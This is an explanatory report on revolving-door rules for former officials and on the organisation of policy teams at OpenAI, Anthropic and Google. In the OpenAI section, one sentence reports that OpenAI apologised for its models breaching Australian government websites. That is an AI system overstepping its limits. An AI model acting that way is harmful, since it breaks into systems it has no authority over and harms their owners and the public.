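Britain's Business Appointment Rules require former ministers to seek advice on almost any outside post before accepting it in the two years after they leave office. They may not lobby the government in that period, and former cabinet ministers normally wait at least three months before starting work. The rules also cover senior civil servants and special advisers, with lighter requirements at lower grades.

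The UK's business appointment rules are not criminal law, but they can cover an official whose only connection to a company is work on general policy, which US law mostly doesn't restrict. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reviewed the most senior cases. It could recommend conditions and publish its advice, but it could not block a job or fine anyone who ignored it.

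The government closed ACOBA on October 13, 2025 and divided its work. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over cases involving former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those involving senior civil servants. The government also said it would expect former ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance pay.

Rishi Sunak's case was one of ACOBA's last big ones. He stepped down as prime minister on July 5, 2024, and in October 2025 the committee published its advice on his part-time posts as a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. In office he had hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up a government institute to test AI models. US law would treat most of that work as general policy, but ACOBA could consider it directly. It warned that people might think he was giving the companies unfair access and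 influence.

The committee did not advise against either job, but it set conditions. Sunak was not to use privileged information from office, lobby the UK government for the companies or advise them on government contracts. He said he would advise Anthropic on global economic and political trends and stay out of UK policy.

Those conditions ended on July 5, 2026, two years after he left office, so they covered only about the first nine months of the two jobs. As long as he remains a member of Parliament, House of Commons rules still forbid him to lobby for anyone who pays him.

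George Osborne did not need to seek advice under the Business Appointment Rules before joining OpenAI, which announced in December 2025 that he would lead its work with national governments. The rules apply for two years after a minister leaves office, and he was chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, until July 2016, so they stopped covering him in July 2018. The time limit makes sense for inside knowledge of the Treasury, which would have been badly out of date by 2025, but less sense for personal standing, since a former chancellor can probably still get a meeting with a foreign finance minister after nine years.

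### The European Union and France: Cédric O

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has separate rules for its political leaders and its staff. For two years after leaving, former commissioners must tell the Commission about planned jobs and may not lobby it on subjects from their old portfolios. For a former president, the period is three years.

EU staff must report new jobs for two years after leaving. If a job is related to their work in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If the institution does not answer within 30 working days, the law treats the job as approved. Senior officials generally may not lobby their former colleagues on matters they handled for a year after leaving. These rules cover staff at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models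 under the AI Act.

France's written rules are stricter. For three years after leaving office, former ministers must get an opinion from the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life before taking paid work in business. The authority can declare a job incompatible with the old post or attach conditions. Former officials also face up to three years in prison if they work for or invest in a company that they supervised or signed contracts with in the previous three years.

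Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs from 2019 until May 2022. He then set up a consultancy, which the High Authority allowed on several conditions, including that he not approach former government colleagues or the departments he had used as minister. Later in 2022, the High Authority opposed his joining the board of Atos, a large French technology company that had dealings with the state.

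Mistral AI, France's leading developer of AI models, was easier for O to join. Its founders started it in spring 2023, and O became a shareholder and adviser while still within his three years. The criminal rule hardly applied, because he could not have supervised or signed a contract with a company that did not exist when he was a minister. He had, however, made French policy on the technology Mistral sells.

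The only remaining limits were the conditions on his consultancy, which ran until May 2025. They restricted his contacts with parts of the French state, but the government appointed him to its committee on generative AI in September 2023. They did not prevent him from campaigning publicly against parts of the draft AI Act, which he did in the summer of 2023. The Commission's rules did not limit his lobbying in Brussels, because he had been a French minister and never an EU official.

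## How OpenAI divides its policy work

OpenAI hired Ball and Driscoll in 2026 for different kinds of work. At least three groups in the company deal with policy. Global Affairs handles relations with governments, a separate team covers national security, and Ball runs Strategic Futures. Most public information about these groups comes from job announcements, executives' biographies, press reports and Ball's accounts, which name most of the people in charge but leave several reporting lines unclear.

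### Global Affairs

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, runs Global Affairs. He worked in the Clinton White House. He later helped Airbnb resist local housing rules and helped set up Fairshake, a super PAC that backs the cryptocurrency industry (Lapowsky, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*). His time in government ended about 25 years ago, so he brings OpenAI experience of political fights more than recent knowledge of any agency.

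Ball called Lehane's group a "traditional policy and lobbying operation" in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview he gave to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution shortly before starting his job. He said its staff react to proposals from all 50 states, the federal government and other countries.

The group also works on infrastructure and elections. In early November 2026, OpenAI posted on its *Global Affairs* news page about standards for AI infrastructure and a new programme called Grid Protectors. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same week, describes a memo in which Lehane looked ahead to the next presidential election. He compared backing a moratorium on data centres to voting for the Iraq war in 2002, a vote that some politicians came to regret.

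Ann O'Leary joined OpenAI in January 2026 as vice president of global policy. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026), she had been chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and a leading policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. She came from the law firm Jenner & Block, where she had worked since 2021, so her move from government was indirect, like Ball's. Her job with Newsom was in state government, so it would fall outside the Revolving Door Project's tracker of Biden officials.

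In September 2026 Global Affairs added three people to work on state policy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* gives their duties and backgrounds:

- Jessica Schumer oversees policy and partnerships in the Northeast. She was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later led Amazon's public policy work in New York. Her father is Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader.
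- Caulder Harvill-Childs leads the same work in the Southeast. He came from Meta and had earlier worked for Jon Burns, the Republican speaker of Georgia's House.
- Thomas MacLellan leads state policy on cyber defence. He has worked for security companies, including Palo Alto Networks, and for the National Governors Association.

These hires fit a strategy that Lehane calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI would like a single federal law on AI, but Congress has not passed one, so the company encourages large states to adopt similar rules, which together become a national standard in practice. Axios credits OpenAI with influencing the AI transparency laws of California and New York. Schumer's region is therefore more important than one would guess from her title, because a New York law may shape what OpenAI does everywhere. Her work on state laws also bears on the federal debate, in which her father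 has a leading part, although her job does not require her to lobby the Senate.

OpenAI also has regional policy staff abroad. Sanghyun Lee, based in Singapore, ran policy and government relations for Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. In October 2026 a source said Lee was leaving after six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). OpenAI had just apologised for its models' breach of Australian government websites, but nobody has publicly linked Lee's departure to it.

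For most of 2026 Lehane also ran communications. Hannah Wong, the chief communications officer, left in January, and OpenAI took ten months to name a successor. *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hazelbaker would start in early December as chief corporate affairs officer, under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the company's reputation, brand, social media and partnerships among her responsibilities, and still describes Lehane as the head of global affairs.

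With Hazelbaker's arrival, lobbying and public messaging are once again under different executives. Umoh's *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge* reported in September that the company was also considering placing the communications post under the chief marketing officer, a job that was then vacant. Wong had reported directly to Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024). Hazelbaker has a wider remit than Wong had but is one reporting level further from Altman.

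### The national security team and Dan Driscoll

Much less is public about the national security team. Ball listed "policy staff from the National Security and Global Affairs teams" among the colleagues he would work with, which implies that OpenAI treats the two teams as separate. He did not name the head of the national security team or that person's manager.

Driscoll may or may not belong to it. OpenAI created the post of senior counselor for him. He will mainly work with governments, industry, universities and allied institutions on modernising national security with AI, and help OpenAI's teams understand what military and security institutions need. The job looks more advisory than managerial. It also suits someone who cannot legally lobby the Pentagon during his first year out of office.

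OpenAI posted the news of Driscoll's appointment under "Global Affairs" on its website, but that is only a subject heading. He could report to Lehane, to the head of the national security team or to someone more senior.

### What Strategic Futures is for

Ball set out his team's remit in Hyperdimensional before he started. It covers four subjects:

- catastrophic risk, meaning the danger that AI causes harm on a very large scale;
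- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same;
- the effect of AI on jobs;
- the relationship between the frontier labs, governments (especially the US federal government) and society.

On all four, the team works on both legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance. Ball expected to do this with a "small, high-agency team" drawn from many disciplines, and he did not require applicants to know machine learning or AI policy.

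Ball's team is small and has a broad remit, so it depends on others at OpenAI. He named the technical staff, the legal team, the executives, the policy staff in Global Affairs and national security, and the Preparedness team, which assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause severe harm. His team is supposed to look six to twelve months ahead, and he expected to spend much of his time with the technical staff because they know best what the next models will do. He said in the interview that a year earlier few people had been discussing children's safety or the electricity and water that data centres use. Lobbyists now have to deal with both, and his team is supposed to spot such issues before legislators introduce bills about them.

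Ball joined mainly because he expects labs themselves to shape important decisions about AI. He said in the interview that governments usually write AI rules that apply when a company releases a model to the public, but a lab can use a new model internally for months before that. If AI begins to speed up AI research, he expects it to do so during those months, when the lab's own staff will decide how far to let it go. He concluded that he could not work out how to govern this period without seeing it from inside.

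The law covers more than he said. California's SB 53, for example, already requires the largest developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But reporting after an assessment still leaves the decision to the company, so his main point holds.

He also argued that governments lack the capacity and expertise to write all the rules AI will need. He compared the labs to the financial firms of the early Dutch Republic and Britain, which needed common trading rules before modern regulators existed to provide them. This view is convenient for a company that would prefer to govern itself, but OpenAI did not persuade him of it, since he had already proposed private governance in his 2025 paper.

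### Ball's right to publish

Ball wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his book, due from Penguin Press in 2027. He is free to disagree publicly with the company and its leaders, and he would not have taken the job otherwise. His manager, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, said in a statement to Axios, "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing."

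This freedom is unusual for a policy executive, but it has limits. Ball said he might have to stay silent on subjects such as lawsuits involving OpenAI, future products and other confidential plans. With lawsuits, he expected to be most constrained when his job gave him private information about the case.

Those exceptions are reasonable for any employer, but they cover much of what makes his position valuable. Outsiders can already read Ball's opinion of a Senate bill, but they cannot learn whether OpenAI followed its own rules when it started using a new model internally. That information could easily count as a confidential plan. His freedom is therefore likely to be more useful in debates about legislation than on internal governance, the subject he joined OpenAI to study.

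The public also has only Ball's description of the agreement. He clearly does not need permission before publishing, but it is less clear what would happen if he published something that angered his employer. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected to be able to explain disagreements without fearing for his job. He also accepted that working at a lab changes how a person communicates. He said other people would need to keep making some of the arguments he had made as an outsider, such as his warnings against a government monopoly on advanced AI.

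### What the team has published

On August 20, 2026, the team launched a blog called Intelligence Age on OpenAI's website. It opened with a disclaimer that the first post reflected only its author's views, as later posts generally would. OpenAI's news site lists Intelligence Age separately from Global Affairs.

The independence Ball described covers his newsletter, his X account and his book. He did not mention a company blog. The disclaimer does not show whether anyone at OpenAI reviews the posts, but it means nobody can hold the company to the recommendations in them.

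In the first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) named concentration of power as the largest and most serious long-run risk from AI. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and workers to pay taxes. Because these people could refuse, rulers had to bargain with them. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and governments can raise money from the output of data centres, rulers will no longer need that cooperation, and people might have very little power even if they still vote.

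Ball wanted a balance in which no person, company or government can dominate the rest. He did not support spreading AI's power as widely as possible, because any malicious person might then be able to harm millions. The principles he listed for the team include protecting individual autonomy, even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth, and keeping collective action against the most serious risks "as narrow and modest as possible".

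He also wanted people to be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, while keeping the right to use AI anonymously in many settings. He acknowledged that these aims conflict and promised more concrete work on balancing them.

The post sets out a research programme and contains no draft law or rule for OpenAI. It gives the team a narrower focus than Ball's announcement did. Concentration of power falls mainly under the fourth of his subjects, the relationship between labs, governments and society, and the post contains little about jobs. Readers can follow this research as it is published, but the team's advice on internal governance may never become public.

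### Who reports to whom

Ball announced his reporting line himself, and OpenAI confirmed Hazelbaker's to Forlini. Brockman in turn reports to Altman, according to The Information.

Lehane's reporting line is less certain. The best clues are two speaker biographies of Kwon. GASA's *Jason Kwon*, on an anti-scam group's events website, lists his responsibilities as policy, legal, risk, social impact research, international, marketing and communications. Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon* has nearly the same list, but with "people" (human resources) instead of marketing and communications.

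Lehane probably reports to Kwon. Both biographies put Kwon in charge of policy and international work, which would normally include Global Affairs. The reference to communications is further evidence, if it dates from the months when Lehane was running the communications team. But neither biography mentions Lehane, and an executive with a "chief" title could also report directly to Altman.

Kwon most likely reports to Altman. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* named him, the chief financial officer and the chief revenue officer among those covering for Fidji Simo, another top executive, during her leave in 2026. Executives at that level usually report to the chief executive, though this does not prove that Kwon does. Anyone who needs a firm answer on Kwon or Lehane could check The Information's subscriber-only chart of more than 30 OpenAI leaders, last updated in July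 2026, and then ask OpenAI whether anything has changed.

| Unit or post | Person in charge | Reports to | How firmly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Futures | Dean Ball | Jason Kwon | Documented by Ball |
| Corporate affairs | Jill Hazelbaker, from December 2026 | Greg Brockman | Confirmed by OpenAI to Fortune |
| Global Affairs | Chris Lehane | Probably Kwon | Inferred from Kwon's biographies |
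| Global policy | Ann O'Leary | Probably Lehane | Inferred from her title and duties |
| National security team | Unknown | Unknown | Ball mentions the team |
| Senior counselor | Dan Driscoll | Unknown | OpenAI announced his duties |
| Chief strategy officer | Jason Kwon | Probably Sam Altman | Inferred from his rank |

### Where the two policy units overlap

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that neither he nor Lehane reports to the other, and that Global Affairs would handle day-to-day dealings with the US government. He expected to have some contact with officials himself, but said he had warned OpenAI not to hire him as a lobbyist because he would be terrible at it.

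The separation keeps urgent bills from crowding out Ball's longer-range work. It also makes his public disagreements with OpenAI easier to tolerate. A lobbyist who criticised the company's position in a newsletter would struggle to defend it to a senator, but defending it to senators is not normally Ball's job.

This arrangement also lets Ball's team propose ambitious ideas under its own name, so OpenAI can take credit for encouraging debate without promising to support those ideas in a legislature. A legislator who likes one of the team's proposals should therefore ask Global Affairs whether OpenAI will back it.

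In practice, the two units' subjects overlap. The California and New York transparency laws deal with catastrophic risk, which is on Ball's list, but they are also state laws, which Lehane's staff handle. There is a similar overlap in relations with the federal government. Both units may also have views on a federal bill about AI and jobs.

If Ball's team decided that outside auditors should inspect models before OpenAI uses them internally, but Global Affairs feared that saying so would encourage a state to pass a stricter law, neither unit could overrule the other. If Lehane does report to Kwon, Kwon could settle the disagreement as manager of both. Otherwise, Altman might have to settle it.

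An internal body called the MAC may also make policy decisions. Ball said in the interview that he would sit on it. He thought the letters stood for "mission advisory" council or committee but could not remember which. Its members include researchers, people from Global Affairs and staff from elsewhere in the company. According to Ball, they "collectively make decisions" about policy and some questions of internal governance.

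That would let both units argue their case in front of colleagues who work for neither. But Ball had not yet attended a meeting when he described the body, and "advisory" is an odd word for one that makes decisions. He did not say who chairs it, whether members vote, or whether Altman can overrule them, so it is not publicly known who has the final say when the two units disagree.

### How the structure developed

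Anna Makanju led OpenAI's global affairs team for three years, until the company restructured it in 2024. She then became vice president of global impact, responsible for making OpenAI's technology accessible around the world. TechStory reported that she would still work with Lehane on policy and remain one of the company's main contacts with governments.

Lehane's rise began with that restructuring. By August 2024 he was vice president of global policy and a member of the executive team, according to Tanna's *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*. By July 2026 he was chief global affairs officer, and O'Leary had his old title.

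While its lobbying side grew, OpenAI lost many of its policy and governance researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the governance team and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left in 2024. Data Phoenix reported that Kokotajlo resigned because he thought the company was putting profit ahead of safety. That October, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was breaking up his team, AGI Readiness. The team had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI.

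A month earlier, Altman had announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Part of its work was to check that OpenAI's internal operations matched the company's stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. The team lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams.

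Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, he planned to support the company's mission by studying how the world will change. A few months later, OpenAI hired Ball to lead a team called Strategic Futures. The two men's descriptions of their jobs don't make clear how the work is divided between them.

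## How Anthropic divides its policy work

Anthropic reorganised its policy work twice in 2026. In March it separated research on AI's effects from its public policy team. In August it created an executive post for relations with governments and appointed a former judge who, until then, had sat on the trust that elects most of the company's directors. Between the two changes, it had two serious disputes with the Trump administration.

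### March: Clark moves to research and Heck takes over policy

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, was head of policy at the start of the year. In October 2025 he published an essay that cautioned against unpredictable AI systems. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called it "fearmongering", the Washington Examiner reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company and the White House generally agreed on AI policy, but he kept asking for enforceable federal safeguards.

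In March Anthropic announced that Clark would become head of public benefit and lead a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, which joined three existing research teams:

- The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do.
- Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in practice.
- Economic Research tracks the effects of AI on jobs and the wider economy.

The Institute also began work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will affect the legal system. Its main task is to tell the public what Anthropic learns by building frontier models, including things only a lab can know. Its staff will also talk to workers and industries that AI may displace, and Anthropic expects these conversations to inform its own decisions.

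None of the three founding hires Anthropic named came directly from government. Matt Botvinick, who leads the work on AI and the rule of law, was a fellow at Yale Law School and had been a research director at Google DeepMind. Anton Korinek is an economist on leave from the University of Virginia. Zoë Hitzig studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI.

Sarah Heck took over the Public Policy team. She had joined Anthropic as head of external affairs after working at Stripe, a payments company, and earlier at the National Security Council. Despite the council's name, her work there does not suggest expertise in cyberattacks or weapons, because she led policy on entrepreneurship abroad and on public diplomacy (communicating with foreign populations). Anthropic did not give the dates of her council job, which anyone checking whether legal restrictions apply to her would need.

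Heck's team works on subjects where the company already has a position. Anthropic listed these as model safety and transparency, protecting households from higher electricity bills, infrastructure investment, export controls and "democratic leadership in AI". The company planned to open its first Washington office that spring.

The division looks similar to OpenAI's. Clark's Institute and Ball's Strategic Futures both study jobs and recursive self-improvement, while Heck's team and Lehane's Global Affairs promote their companies' positions. But Ball is also responsible for legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance, neither of which Anthropic assigned to the Institute. Clark manages people who test the models, while Ball depends on OpenAI's Preparedness team for testing.

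Anthropic presented the Institute as a response to the speed of AI progress. No public evidence supports the idea that the company moved Clark to calm the White House, though the timing loosely fits.

### Disputes with the US government

Also in March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, in effect blacklisting its technology. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026). Anthropic sued. At a July hearing, a federal judge in California seemed to doubt that the Pentagon had acted on a credible threat rather than in retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Rationale For Anthropic Risk Label*. The case was still in court in early August.

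In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stopped the company from selling them to foreigners. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5. The administration lifted the controls after about three weeks, once Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

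The Pentagon objected to the terms on which Anthropic sold its models, and the Commerce Department objected to how the company handled the security of a product it had already released. Neither dispute was about a bill in Congress, and a lobbying team could not have settled either one alone. Sales staff, lawyers, security engineers and executives all had a part in responding. A company in that position has a reason to want one senior person who can speak to governments for all of them.

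### August: Cuéllar becomes chief global affairs officer

On August 4 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. He leads its work on policy, "strategic international engagement" and relations with governments worldwide. He works from the San Francisco headquarters and reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a spokesperson told Reuters (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

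Cuéllar has moved between government, universities and non-profit organisations for most of his career. He worked under three presidents and was a special assistant in Barack Obama's White House, where he dealt with regulation and public safety. He was later a justice of the California Supreme Court, and until July 2026 he ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He has also served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and a State Department advisory board.

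Cuéllar's most relevant public role was co-leading a working group that advised California on frontier AI. Unusually, it was not a full-time government job. The group's 2025 study helped shape SB 53, the state's AI transparency law. Anthropic, his new employer, endorsed the bill and is covered by the law. Section 207 does not restrict his use of his working group experience, since the work was for a state. A search of former federal officials might find him through his time under Obama but miss his work for California.

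Anthropic hired Cuéllar, a Democrat, to repair relations with a Republican administration. The company's spokesperson told Dastin that it had chosen a consensus builder. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, predicted that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions, though Cass is a friend of his. Anthropic has other ways to reach Republicans, including a board member and outside lobbyists who worked for Trump.

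### How Heck and Clark relate to Cuéllar

Anthropic did not mention Heck or Clark when it announced Cuéllar's job, so the relationship between the three has to come from their duties.

Heck very probably reports to Cuéllar. His remit includes policy and government relations, her team's work, and Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) says he oversees both public policy and global government relations. To do that, he would almost certainly have to manage the head of Public Policy, unless he has replaced her or Anthropic has changed her job. If she reported directly to Daniela Amodei before August, his arrival moved her one level down.

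Clark probably does not report to Cuéllar. The Institute's teams do research, which is not among Cuéllar's announced responsibilities, and Clark is a co-founder whose post Anthropic created for him five months earlier. But "policy" could include the Institute's work on AI and the law, so it would not be very surprising to learn that Clark's unit had joined global affairs.

If Clark and Cuéllar are equals, their units will sometimes disagree. Suppose the Frontier Red Team found that a new model could break into a common type of industrial system. Clark's Institute exists partly to report such findings candidly, but Cuéllar might want to brief the Commerce Department first, especially after the dispute in June. Daniela Amodei would be the natural person to settle the disagreement, assuming that Clark also reports to her.

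### The chief executive's single direct report

Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that only his chief of staff reports to him and that the executive team reports to Daniela Amodei. This means a policy chief's rank at Anthropic can't be judged, as it normally would be, by whether they report to the chief executive or to another executive.

The reporting lines of Cuéllar and the communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, both fit this account. De Marigny already reported to the president in November 2025, according to *Scoop*, an Axios story on her promotion. Her department, which also includes the editorial and brand teams, had about 80 people at the time.

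Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, the highest reporting line open to any executive there except the chief of staff. His position therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic ranks government relations below its most important functions. At OpenAI, Hazelbaker also reports to the president, but this places her one level lower than her predecessor was.

The executives all report to Daniela Amodei, either directly or through someone on her team, so a reporting line to her reveals little about how much the company values any one of them. Whether they report to her directly is more informative. Heck probably reports to someone on her team.

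Taken literally, Dario Amodei's remark also means that his sister does not report to him. She would then answer to the board of directors, which she chairs.

He is still active in policy, though. In late September he and other AI chief executives met at the White House and signed a joint commitment to regulate themselves. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that he had also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. None of the policy staff therefore report to Anthropic's best-known policy advocate. They presumably talk to him often, but the organisation chart would not show it.

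| Unit or post | Person in charge | Reports to | How firmly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global affairs | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Daniela Amodei | Anthropic confirmed it to Reuters |
| Public Policy | Sarah Heck | Probably Cuéllar | Inferred from his remit |
| Anthropic Institute | Jack Clark | Probably Daniela Amodei | Inferred from Dario Amodei's remark |
| Communications | Sasha de Marigny | Daniela Amodei | Axios reported it in 2025 |
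| International special envoy | Jeffrey Bleich | Unknown | Legal press reported the appointment |
| Political programmes | Anthropic was recruiting in October 2026 | Unknown | Job advertisement gives the duties |

### The envoy and the 2028 election programme

The last two posts in the table overlap with Cuéllar's responsibilities. Jeffrey Bleich, a former diplomat, joined Anthropic in August 2025 as general counsel. He reported to the chief legal officer, Brian Israel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm’s Funding Push* (2025). A year later he became an international special envoy and his colleague Elena Leichty took over as general counsel, according to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*.

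Bleich's job as envoy is to coordinate with foreign governments, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*. Since Cuéllar leads international engagement, Bleich may well report to him, but he could also still report to Israel, or to the president. A foreign official who hears from both Cuéllar and Bleich would have good reason to ask which of them can make a commitment.

In October Anthropic advertised for someone to build a "presidential engagement" programme for the 2028 election. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) describes an in-house team that will explain AI policy to candidates of both parties, help executives set political strategy, and run the company's political funding.

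The experts she consulted found this unusual. Companies often handle campaigns through their government affairs staff, but Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, had not seen one set up such a formal programme. He saw it as an attempt to shape or prevent regulation. "Shape" seems more accurate, since Anthropic publicly asks for some regulation, though a company can ask for regulation and still oppose the rules that would cost it most.

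The programme is also relevant to the revolving door. The job includes planning for the transition, the weeks between an election and the inauguration when a new president chooses officials. Many of those officials will have advised the campaign. If the programme goes to plan, Anthropic's staff will have spent two years explaining AI to some of the people who later regulate it, without anyone changing employer. The tracker and the lobbying register would detect little of this contact, because a campaign adviser who holds no public office is not a government official.

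### Moves through the trust and the board

Some former officials serve on the bodies that oversee Anthropic's managers. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company and advise its leaders on the benefits and risks of AI.

Cuéllar joined the Trust on January 21, 2026. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, he planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. By August 4 he had accepted the job at Anthropic and left the Trust, which began looking for a fourth member again.

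He had been a trustee for six and a half months. The Trust elects most of the board, which oversees Daniela Amodei, who is now his manager. He left the Trust to take the job, so he almost certainly discussed it while still a trustee. Anthropic did not disclose when those talks began or whether he stayed out of the Trust's decisions during them. Section 208, the law on federal officials' job talks, does not cover a private company's trustees, which leaves the matter to the company's own rules.

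Anthropic may have hired Cuéllar simply because it needed someone with experience of government and he already knew the company and its leaders. But outsiders cannot tell whether the prospect of a job made him less demanding as a trustee.

Chris Liddell joined the board on February 13, five years after Trump's first term ended, so any cooling-off period had long expired. Anthropic noted in its announcement that he had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, so the company could have wanted him as much for the stock market listing as for his contacts in Washington.

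The Trust elected the directors Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. If it also elected Liddell, Cuéllar, as a trustee, probably helped choose a director who now supervises the management team that Cuéllar has since joined.

Anthropic also takes advice from former officials who are neither directors nor employees. The national security council that includes Lisa Gordon-Hagerty started in August 2025 with eleven members, among them Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. Anthropic asked them to identify uses of AI that would strengthen the United States and its allies, and to deepen the company's partnerships with public bodies, which is closer to selling to government than to drafting laws.

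### What the stock market registration adds

On October 26 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

That founders' company has seven initial members: Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders. Clark is almost certainly one of the five, because the only co-founder reported missing is Ben Mann, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). Clark gave up the policy post in March. He and Cuéllar are equals on the staff chart, but Clark would have more power in a disagreement because he shares in a controlling vote and Cuéllar does not.

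Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that.

Readers can also check the filing's "Management" section, where companies list their executive officers, to see whether Cuéllar is one. Under US securities rules, the term covers a company's president, the vice presidents in charge of its main units or functions, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. "Policy" here means the company's own direction, not legislation, so a head of global affairs may or may not qualify. The cover identifies only two executives by title, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president, which does not settle Cuéllar's status. Executive officers of a listed company must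 also file public reports of the shares they own, so readers can search for Cuéllar's name in the regulator's database as a second check.

Leaving him off the list would mean that Anthropic does not regard his post as one that sets the direction of the whole company, though he could still be important. A reader could not learn this from the word "chief" in his title.

In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that its work with policymakers and its public statements on AI safety could lead government bodies to target it "disproportionately or selectively". Rahman (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that this could include investigations, licensing restrictions and action against employees' visas. US immigration authorities approved 219 people for skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years.

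Earlier that month, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had reported a similar warning in the company's prospectus, about lost revenue and damage to its reputation. These warnings deserve more weight than usual because the government had already blacklisted Anthropic's technology and restricted its exports that year. A warning alone is weak evidence that anyone expects the harm, since companies list every risk they can think of in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings also put Cuéllar in an awkward position, because his department's work includes public advocacy that, by the company's own account, could cost it money.

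The federal government is still a customer, however. On October 27, the day after the filing, Anthropic announced a new agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships* page, the agreement gives government buyers a 40 percent discount on Claude.

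## Where Google, Microsoft and Meta place their policy chiefs

Google, Microsoft and Meta had large policy departments long before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. At each company, the executive in charge of policy also runs another function, and that second role shapes the policy department a former official would join.

### Google: policy and law under one executive

Kent Walker, who is in charge of policy and lobbying at Google, is also the company's most senior lawyer. Google's profile, *Kent Walker*, calls him president of global affairs and mentions his oversight of its dealings with governments. The proxy statement that Alphabet, Google's parent company, sends to shareholders adds two titles missing from the profile, chief legal officer and company secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief's Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026).

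US securities rules make a listed company publish the pay of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executive officers. Alphabet's proxy statement lists Walker's pay, so the company must consider him an executive officer. Cuéllar may or may not have that status at Anthropic. Walker almost certainly reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. His $29 million in pay is a poor measure of how much Google values policy work, because he has handled legal matters there for two decades and global affairs for only five years.

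Walker's time in government ended more than 20 years ago. He was a federal prosecutor in San Francisco and Washington and advised the US attorney general on technology policy, according to Evidence Action's *Kent Walker*. He then worked at several internet companies before joining Google in 2006.

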